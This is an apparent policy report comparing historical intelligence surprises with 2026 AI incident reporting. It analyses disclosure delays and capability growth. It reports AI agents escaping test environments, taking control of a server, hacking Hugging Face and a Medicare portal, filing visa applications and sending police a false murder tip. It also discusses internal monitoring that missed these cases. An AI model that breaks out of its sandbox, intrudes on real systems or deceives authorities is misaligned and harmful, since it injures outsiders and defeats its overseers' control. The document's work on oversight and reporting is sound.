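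Neither announcement defined an incident. InfoCom, a Greek technology magazine, noted at the time that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Bessent narrowed the scope slightly on 10 November, when he described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to "serious incidents" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In the same speech, he said he expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. American officials might learn from this how China tests for hacking skill, but they would not necessarily see any model's results.

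The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next session of the AI dialogue. Officials had agreed to use it to work out further details of their cooperation.

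The channel seems best suited to an accident that one side might mistake for an attack. If an agent under test in Hangzhou broke into an American hospital, Beijing could quickly say that nobody had ordered it. Washington would also learn from the message that a Chinese model could do this, so Beijing might delay it or leave out details. American officials would have the same incentive if an American company's agent got into a Chinese network.

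If the Hangzhou engineer only found the ability and told a manager, there would be no incident to report. IFP proposes using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways of checking that each side follows them. Such guidelines could include a promise to give notice of certain abilities before anyone misuses them. Each government would then have to decide whether it wanted the other to know how far its best developers had got.

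## How governments detected earlier technological surprises

During and after the Cold War, the US government usually learned of foreign advances without notice from the country that made them. Declassified files and later histories show what US officials expected in four such cases, when they received the first evidence and what they did with it.

| Surprise | Earlier estimate | First clear sign | Delay | Main reason for the delay |
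|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test, 29 August 1949 | Mid-1953 most likely | Radioactive dust on an aircraft's filters | 5 days to the first sign, 25 to the public announcement | Scientists needed time to confirm the finding |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | Possible during 1957 | Soviet statements before the launch | None after the launch; the public had no official warning before it | A CIA official distrusted the evidence, and the president thought the event unimportant |
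| Soviet biological weapons programme, from the mid-1970s | Suspected, but on an unknown scale | Anthrax outbreak in 1979 | About ten years from the outbreak to a full account | Civilian cover and no inspections |
| Indian nuclear tests, 11 May 1998 | No imminent change of policy | Satellite pictures about six hours before | Analysts reportedly saw them after the tests | Nobody expected a test, so nobody was on alert |

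### Radioactive dust over the Pacific

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, sooner than the CIA had expected. The agency had thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 only "remotely possible", according to the declassified documents that Burr (2009) collected and edited. Its analysts did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American bomb project, and that information saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

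The US Air Force detected the first Soviet atomic test within a week because it had orders to look for foreign nuclear activity. Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, had given the air arm that job in September 1947, and a basic detection network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. On 3 September, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected dust from the air on filters. Technicians checked the filters with a Geiger counter and found traces of radioactivity.

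This was the network's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111, so the staff had good reason to expect another false alarm. They could find out because a nuclear explosion produces radioactive elements that decay at known rates, so the proportions in a sample show roughly how old the debris is. More aircraft collected dust, and the navy found debris in rainwater. A contractor and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed samples separately. The Weather Bureau traced the winds back and dated the explosion to between 27 and 29 August. The scientists could also tell that the bomb contained plutonium.

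President Truman received a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific on 9 September, according to Foreign Policy, and announced the test on 23 September. Checking therefore took up most of the 25-day warning lag, which was worthwhile given the 111 false alarms.

The CIA's estimates office did much worse. On 20 September, 22 days after the explosion and after another part of the government had detected it, the office repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Burr attributes this to analysts who had little contact with scientific intelligence. They had also failed to consider reports from the CIA's own agents about a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany that made purified calcium, which is used to produce uranium metal.

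### A launch that the president expected

American intelligence agencies made good forecasts of the Soviet Union's 1957 Sputnik launch. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) shows that they estimated in December 1955 that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that it could do so that year. Soviet scientists discussed their plans at conferences, and in July 1957 the CIA reported that one of them had told a colleague to expect a launch in September or October.

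Ryan and Keeley distinguish strategic warning, which is notice that a rival plans to do something or can do it, from tactical warning, which is notice of when it will happen. President Eisenhower had strategic warning of Sputnik. The CIA also had tactical warning, but Colonel Jack White, the head of the agency's missile division, did not pass it on. Eloise Page, who worked in a CIA unit that collected scientific intelligence, recalled in an interview years later that her unit had narrowed the launch to between 20 September and 4 October. She urged White to tell policymakers, but he refused because the information came from the Soviets, whose public statements he did not believe. Sputnik was launched on 4 October.

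Page may have remembered her evidence as better than it was. She dated it to May, but Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that gave the months of the launch. White also had some reason for his distrust, since a Soviet scientist said at the end of September that the satellite was still undergoing tests. But the July report supports the outline of Page's story, and White could have passed on the dates with a note of his doubts.

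Better information about the timing might not have changed what the president did. Advisers had told him that the first country to launch a satellite would gain prestige. He still chose a rocket that would be ready a year later than the army's alternative, because he wanted a better scientific instrument and did not want to slow missile work. He expected the satellite but misjudged the public's reaction.

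Most members of Congress had heard nothing about the satellite estimate. The CIA had briefed a small group of senior members, and a congressman who was probably not among them accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch". In a January 1958 memo, the CIA said it had found no record of mentioning the estimate in its missile briefings to two important committees.

Ryan was a CIA analyst and Keeley worked on the agency's history staff, according to Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), so the agency was judging its own record. The CIA also claims, in its introduction to a set of declassified documents, that its scientists reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. But Ryan and Keeley's evidence shows that an article of 27 June hedged about the date, and that on 5 July the CIA's director wrote that his staff could not yet give a probability for when the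 launch would come. An internal review in 1958 noted that the agency had correctly said the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957, but had never predicted that they would.

### Laboratories under civilian cover

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or producing biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began building a large weapons research organisation, Biopreparat, and hid it behind a civilian cover, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Satellites were of limited use because a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons.

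The first strong sign of the Soviet biological weapons program came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The CIA blamed weapons research, but the outbreak showed only that something had gone wrong at one site, not that the site was part of a national network.

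Official scientific contacts continued but did not settle the question. On 6 October 1989, a National Academy of Sciences delegation met Soviet scientists in Moscow to discuss how to control biological weapons (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). The next day the Americans visited a military medical institute in Leningrad. About three weeks later Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in the same city, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris.

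Wright's *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) recalls that the defector described a network of secret Soviet laboratories where several thousand scientists and technicians worked on anthrax, plague, Ebola and other diseases. Western governments had held suspicions for a decade, but they needed his account of the programme's size and organisation before they could put precise questions to Moscow. The Soviet leadership still rebuffed American and British protests, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). The Spectator (1993) wrote that no British newspaper or magazine had named Pasechnik before its own article, which appeared more than three years after he defected.

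An insider can also lie. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose account of mobile weapons laboratories was false. Pasechnik was easier to believe because he had run one of the institutes and his account fitted what had happened at Sverdlovsk. A second senior scientist from Biopreparat, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

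### Pictures that nobody read in time

India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, so American analysts knew that it could do so again. In March 1998 a coalition took office led by the Bharatiya Janata Party, whose manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". On 13 April, 28 days before India held new nuclear tests, the CIA circulated a paper suggesting that no change in nuclear policy was imminent (Richelson 2006, *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*).

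US agencies watched the test site at Pokhran regularly but not constantly, as Best explains in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (1998). In late 1995 they spotted preparations there, and many observers believe that an American protest persuaded India to stop. India also learned from the protest what US satellites could see. Clark (2021) describes how Indian planners used that knowledge to design an elaborate deception. In 1998 they avoided conspicuous preparations and told only a small circle about the planned tests. Indian leaders also told visiting American officials that they would do nothing hasty.

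Satellites still recorded some of India's preparations for its May 1998 nuclear tests. One detected bulldozers near the site on 8 May, according to American press reports relayed by Rediff (1998). *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?* (CBS News), citing the Washington Post, reports that another took clear pictures of preparations six hours before the explosions. Earlier pictures had looked routine, so none of the analysts responsible for India was on alert that Sunday night, Diamond writes in *India able to evade satellites* (1998). According to CBS, they saw the new pictures when they came to work on Monday, after the tests. Rediff instead reports that an analyst raised the alarm soon after 3 a.m. If that was Washington time, officials still had only about three hours before the tests.

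Seismic stations recorded the explosions immediately, but that was too late for a warning. In an oral history published by ADST, a group that interviews retired diplomats, a State Department official recalled that an assistant interrupted his morning meeting to tell him about a CNN report.

Retired Admiral David Jeremiah investigated the failure for the CIA's director. He said at a press conference (CIA, 1998) that one analyst had been regularly assigned to the problem. The agencies could also take far more pictures than their staff could study. Richelson's documents show that reviewers had raised a similar problem after India's 1974 test, which also surprised Washington, and had recommended making sure that interpreters examined the images analysts asked for.

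Jeremiah put even more weight on what people expected. Officials had assumed that Indian politicians would drop a campaign promise once they saw the consequences, as they thought Western politicians would. An analyst who believed this had little reason to look closely at a picture of a bulldozer. Jeremiah doubted that a timely warning would have stopped the tests, but it would have let Washington try.

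### Signal, noise and hindsight

Roberta Wohlstetter's history *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gives the best-known explanation of such failures. She called evidence that points to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it noise. In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where warships lay in Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers read the message weeks before the Japanese attack of 7 December. But Tokyo was asking about ships in other ports too, and American officials had good reasons to expect an attack in South-East Asia. Wohlstetter concluded that Washington had plenty of relevant information but failed to pick it out from the rest. Collecting more information can make this harder, because it also adds noise.

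Her account fits Pokhran in part. Jeremiah had ten analysts review the old evidence for about five days, and they could piece together signs that something might be going on. But they were working on a single question and already knew that India had tested. The analyst on the job in May had seen similar activity at the site come and go for years.

The political scientist Ariel Levite objected to this kind of reasoning in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987). He argued that Wohlstetter could tell signals from noise only because she knew where the Japanese had struck. Historians who study only failures will always find some overlooked clue, so Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway six months later. Before Midway, codebreakers had learned the target and the approximate date, and American commanders acted on this information. In his view, the main problem at Pearl Harbor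 was a lack of good information rather than a failure to recognise it.

If Wohlstetter's explanation is right, a government should hire better analysts and make them question their assumptions, but if Levite's is right, it should first get better evidence.

The same agencies watched Pokhran in 1995 and 1998, which allows a comparison like Levite's. The 1995 pictures were also poor, and Burr (2013) quotes a description of them as "as clear as mud", but analysts still saw signs of a test. By 1998 India was hiding its work better, which supports Levite, but useful pictures also went unread, which supports Wohlstetter. Jeremiah described the shares of American failure and Indian success in the surprise as "about equal".

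Hindsight can also distort judgements of recent surprises. DeepSeek's releases in late 2024 look like a plain warning to anyone who knows that R1 followed, but analysts at the time were also reading about many other models that led to nothing remarkable. Written forecasts make such judgements fairer because a reviewer can compare them with the result. UK AISI's prediction about its Zero Energy network was useful for this reason. An agency could also write down in advance which observations would change its mind.

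### How far the cases apply to AI

The atomic test was easy to confirm because it sent across borders a mixture of material that no natural event produces. A new ability in an AI model releases no such material. In the hospital example, the engineer's test used a little electricity and left a record on the company's own computers. A data centre is visible from outside, but, like a Biopreparat laboratory, it can do harmless or dangerous work with the same equipment.

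The decision to assign someone to look carries over better to AI. Eisenhower gave the air force its task two years before the Soviet test, when analysts thought the bomb was nearly six years away. Had he waited until they thought a test was likely, no aircraft would have been carrying filters in September 1949. A government that expects no jump in AI capability this year likewise has reason to pay for testers now, because its forecast may be wrong. Pokhran shows that it also needs enough of them to review results as they arrive, including at night and on weekends.

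Whether officials believe a report depends partly on whether others can repeat the observation. In 1949 several laboratories measured the debris from the Soviet atomic test, and senior scientists reviewed the results before Truman announced it. Page had only reports of what Soviet scientists had said, which White could dismiss. An AI company's private briefing is closer to Page's evidence unless officials can run the model themselves.

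Pasechnik had to flee his country to speak, but an employee in San Francisco can telephone a federal agency, though the law protects the caller only in some cases. Insiders should therefore be a better source on American AI developers than they were on Soviet laboratories. They also matter more, because governments cannot detect an AI advance by collecting radioactive dust, as they can a nuclear test.

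The largest difference is that in all four earlier cases a foreign government held the knowledge, and American agencies had to spy on that government or wait for it to act. The comparison works reasonably well for a secret Chinese model but badly for OpenAI or Anthropic, because they are private firms under American law. Congress can require them to report and officials can ask to test their models, but the law sharply limits intelligence agencies' spying on American companies. For these developers the closest precedent is the exchange between Page and White, in which the information was already in friendly hands and one person decided not to pass it on.

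The American agencies in 1949 and 1998 also knew what kind of event to look for. An explosion has a time, a place and a size, and seismologists in different countries can agree that it happened. Nobody has agreed on a comparable event for AI. An agency told to watch for a capability jump would first have to decide which abilities count, how reliably a model must show them, and which tools the model may use.

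## Reporting delays measured against the speed of AI progress

President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test 25 days after it took place, and the Soviet Union had not built a better bomb by then. If officials learn of an AI model 25 days late, a stronger one may already exist. How much a reporting delay matters depends on how long it lasts and how fast models improve.

Several incidents in 2026 have enough known dates to measure the reporting delay. In all of them, a model did something its developer had not intended, so they show how fast companies report trouble, which may differ from how fast they report new capabilities. Fewer dates are available for reports of new capabilities, because companies rarely say when they first contacted an official.

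### Six incidents

| Incident in 2026 | Event | Developer finds it | A government hears from the developer | Public learns of the developer's role | Days to find, then to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 21 July | 7, then at most 1 |
| OpenAI's agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | At most 54, then at least 29 |
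| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | By 30 July | 30 July | 85–114 for the earliest, then at most 6 |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into another system | January | August | Not public | September | 182–242, then unknown |
| A Claude model submits 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | About four months for the first, then roughly 1–2 weeks |
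| A Claude model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72, then 9 |

In all five cases where both intervals are known, the company took longer to find the incident than to report it. Legal deadlines usually start when the company discovers an incident, so a shorter deadline would have affected only the smaller part of the delay.

The Hugging Face attack looks like the fastest case. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about a break-in by 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. But OpenAI's August technical report describes warning signs going back almost eight weeks. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a software server and reaching the internet when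 they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff linked the activity to a cyber test but advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. They shut it down, told the software's maker about the flaw the next day, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the attack.

The staff had seen the signs without understanding them. The agents had also shown impressive skill by then, taking over the server on 26 June through a previously unknown flaw. An official who wanted to know how well models can hack would have found news of that takeover more useful than a later message about who had attacked Hugging Face. A reporting rule triggered by harm to outsiders would not have required OpenAI to report the takeover.

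Anthropic did not notice the breaches because it was not looking for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found all three cases by the next day. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything, so officials would not have heard from them either. If Anthropic had run the same search weekly since April, it could have found the earliest breach within about eight days.

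That search missed the January breach because it left out some test records from models that had reached the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found no further cases as serious as the first four. Such a filter would be much harder to write for an ability nobody has thought of.

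When a government body runs the test, news doesn't have to pass through the company first. Anthropic notes that UK AISI itself reported an incident from its testing of Claude Mythos 5.

The State Department processed none of the visa applications, and the model had not hacked the department's systems. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, relaying a report by Axios, states that Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and messaged the department on 8 October.

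The true delays are probably longer on average than these, because the table includes only incidents that a company found and disclosed. For example, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems in May, and outside researchers revealed this in September.

### Ninety-five days in Australia

The breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is the only case in which outsiders can follow the news through every stage. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them by date.

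OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco, the agent broke into the statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI emailed the government 83 days later, counting in either country's dates. Politicians and newspapers have said 84 days, but that figure counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

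| Stage | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | 19 June: the agent enters the portal | By 12 August: OpenAI's security team records the incident | At most 54 |
| Decide | 12 August | 10 September: OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | At least 29 |
| Transmit | 10 September | 11 September: staff read the email | 1.5 |
| Understand | 11 September | 22 September: OpenAI briefs officials | About 11 |

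OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It said it spent the following month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company had wanted to send a detailed account after finishing its investigation, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's Sam Altman earlier in September and says Altman did not mention the breach.

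The email went to a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that the inbox attracts hoaxes. Checking it every hour would have saved a day and a half at most. A phone call on 12 August, even with incomplete findings, could have saved more than four weeks.

The agency's testers confirmed the flaw on 15 September, took the portal offline that evening and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency. They rated the incident's impact "low". That was reasonable for the data, mainly health statistics and internal file names, but the rating did not account for what the agent's success showed about the model. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. The institute was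 told only after a member of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had contacted it. The agency's head of cyber security replied that the agency had first focused on verifying the flaw, limiting the damage and looking for other intrusions.

Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The news reached the AI Safety Institute four days after the agency took the portal offline, and officials waited three more days for OpenAI's explanation.

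### Growth during a delay

If a measure of ability doubles every T days, then during a delay of d days it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(d/T)

The usual measure of progress in AI models is the time horizon. METR estimated in January 2026 that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later that year, UK AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, or 122 days. At METR's rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(90/89), or 2.02, during a 90-day reporting delay. If the best model had a horizon of ten hours when a company wrote its report, the best model would have a horizon of about 20 hours by the time an official read it, or nearly 17 hours at the slower rate.

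| Delay | T = 89 days | T = 122 days | T = 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days, New York's and Illinois's limit for incident reports | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 15 days, California's limit | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 83 days, from the Medicare breach to the email | 1.91 | 1.60 | 1.34 |
| 90 days, about the interval between quarterly summaries | 2.02 | 1.67 | 1.37 |

The last column uses the rate from METR's data for the whole period since 2019. To estimate T, researchers plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives T. Much of the disagreement about T comes from the choice of start date. METR's January data give 131 days if the line starts in 2023 and 89 if it starts in 2024. Someone who believes that progress sped up permanently in 2024 will choose 89, while someone who suspects a temporary burst will prefer to fit the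 line over a longer period.

The estimates also depend on the success rate used, and UK AISI's 4.2 months was for the 80% horizon. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and so should lengthen its estimate by a few days. The dispute is hard to settle using newer models, because many of their horizons are too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably.

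The dispute hardly matters for a 15-day deadline, because measured capability grows 12% in that time at the fastest rate and 5% at the slowest. It matters much more for quarterly reports. At the fastest rate, a quarterly summary describes models half as capable by this measure as those in use when officials read it. At the slowest rate, the summary is out of date but still a fair guide to current models.

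The same formula can compare reforms. Under the two recent estimates of T, horizons grow by 9% to 12% during California's 15-day deadline, and cutting the deadline to three days would reduce that growth to about 2%. If OpenAI had found the Medicare breach in a week instead of 54 days, it would have saved 47 days, during which horizons grow by 31% to 44%. Regular searches of test records would therefore probably do more for early warning than shorter deadlines, although a company that searches often but then waits a month to report loses much of the benefit.

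None of these factors measures danger. A model with a 20-hour horizon is not twice as dangerous as one with a ten-hour horizon. The added danger depends on which tasks take between ten and 20 hours, and hacking into a hospital may or may not be one of them.

### Two models, 41 days apart

The formula spreads progress evenly over time, but companies release models on particular days. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. On 3 September, 41 days later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness.

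The score had more than doubled. Steady growth would have raised it to 41.5% if its doubling time were 89 days, and to 38.1% if it were 122 days. Steady growth would explain the whole rise only if the doubling time were about 39 days.

That would be a poor forecast, because another doubling would take the score above 100%. ARC-AGI-3 also measures something different from a time horizon, and the two models come from different companies. The comparison is useful mainly for its timing. An official who read a report on 10 September about the best model of 26 August would have missed the entire rise, even though the information was only 15 days old. A report on 16 August about the best model of 1 August would have been just as late, but no higher score had been published in between.

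If rises like this one came exactly every 41 days, a 15-day delay would include one about 37% of the time. Most late reports would then leave officials no worse informed, but a minority would give them a score less than half the current one. An average growth rate of 9% or 12% doesn't show this difference. It therefore makes little sense to set the same time limit for routine updates and news of a large change. A company could send ordinary scores every quarter without much loss if it also had to call officials within a day or two when a new model far exceeded the last one.

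### The weeks before release

Trend lines of this kind use release dates, but Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement. If 42 days were typical, the best model inside a company would be ahead of the best public one by a factor of 1.27 at the slower recent rate and 1.39 at the faster.

Any delay that officials count from release leaves out the 42 days of internal use before it. A report that arrives 15 days after release arrives 57 days after internal use began, and horizons grow by a factor of 1.38 to 1.56 in that time. A report that arrives 90 days after release arrives 132 days after internal use began, and horizons grow by a factor of 2.12 to 2.80. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because the company may keep improving the model during internal use, and its staff may not have the full ability from the first day.

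Some models are never released. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. One of Anthropic's breaches also involved an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. A trend line fitted to releases omits such models, and a deadline that runs from release never starts for them.

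### Fast reports and accurate ones

Companies can object that short deadlines produce thin or mistaken reports, and too many for officials to read. Anthropic's experience supports the first concern. Six days after finding its three breaches, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, and Claude seemed to have taken real systems for part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. The company wrote that its initial claims had been too strong and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the early analysis. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic was now most concerned about Mythos 5's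 recklessness.

An official who relied on the July account would have asked mainly about network settings, although the models' behaviour also needed attention. But Anthropic did not withdraw any of the three cases. It was right about the break-ins in its early report but too confident about their cause, which suggests that a first notice should report what happened and leave the explanation for later.

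Hugging Face largely did this. In its 16 July notice, the company described access to limited internal data and said it was still assessing the effects on customers. It added a detailed timeline on 27 July and later corrected its account of the attack's length and a third party's role, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Readers of the first notice had less information but knew what was still uncertain.

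OpenAI handled its two incidents differently. It announced its part in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it. Its technical report and an analysis by METR and Redwood Research both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Had OpenAI waited for those documents before disclosing its role, the news would have come 36 days later, enough time for horizons to grow by 23% to 32%. It did wait in the Medicare case, perhaps because nobody in Australia knew there was anything to ask about, whereas Hugging Face had already made its attack public and was looking for the culprit.

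The five-paragraph email that OpenAI eventually sent to Australia gave the agency's testers enough information to confirm the flaw and close the portal within five days. OpenAI may not have known everything in it on 12 August, but the agency did not need a finished investigation to start repairs.

Older reporting systems offer some evidence about overload. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives organisations 72 hours to report many leaks of personal data. That September James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, said its reporting line was receiving about 500 calls a week. Roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to staff, that their case did not need reporting. He also complained of incomplete reports, a problem the regulation was meant to limit by letting organisations supply information in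 phases. NIS2, a later EU directive on cyber security, sets explicit phases, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

Aviation shows that a well-staffed office can handle far more reports than that. NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many about mistakes that hurt nobody. Analysts screen every report and study some in depth. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to report promptly. AI incidents are less familiar than a missed altitude, so each report would take longer to understand.

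There are also far fewer frontier developers than pilots. If six companies each sent one notice a week, officials would receive 312 a year. The number could rise steeply if companies reported everything their monitoring flagged, since Anthropic's filter alone picked out 9.2 million transcripts. The workload therefore depends much more on the threshold for reporting than on the deadline, and a company can meet a short deadline if it has to report only a few serious cases.

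Delay is easier to justify when publication would help attackers. In September OpenAI adopted a framework under which it publishes simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Incidents that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", where the company promises an initial public notice only "as soon as possible". It makes sense to keep a flaw out of the news until someone has fixed it, but that does not justify withholding it from the system's owner, who has to fix it, or from a cyber agency that can keep it confidential.

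The false murder tip needed even less investigation. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), Anthropic found on 28 September that Claude had invented a sighting near a Philadelphia crime scene and submitted it through a tips website. *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* reports that Anthropic told the police nine days later and published its account hours after they criticised the delay. A spam filter had stopped the tip before detectives saw it. If it had reached them, they could have spent those nine days on a false lead, which Anthropic could have prevented with a one-line message on the first day.
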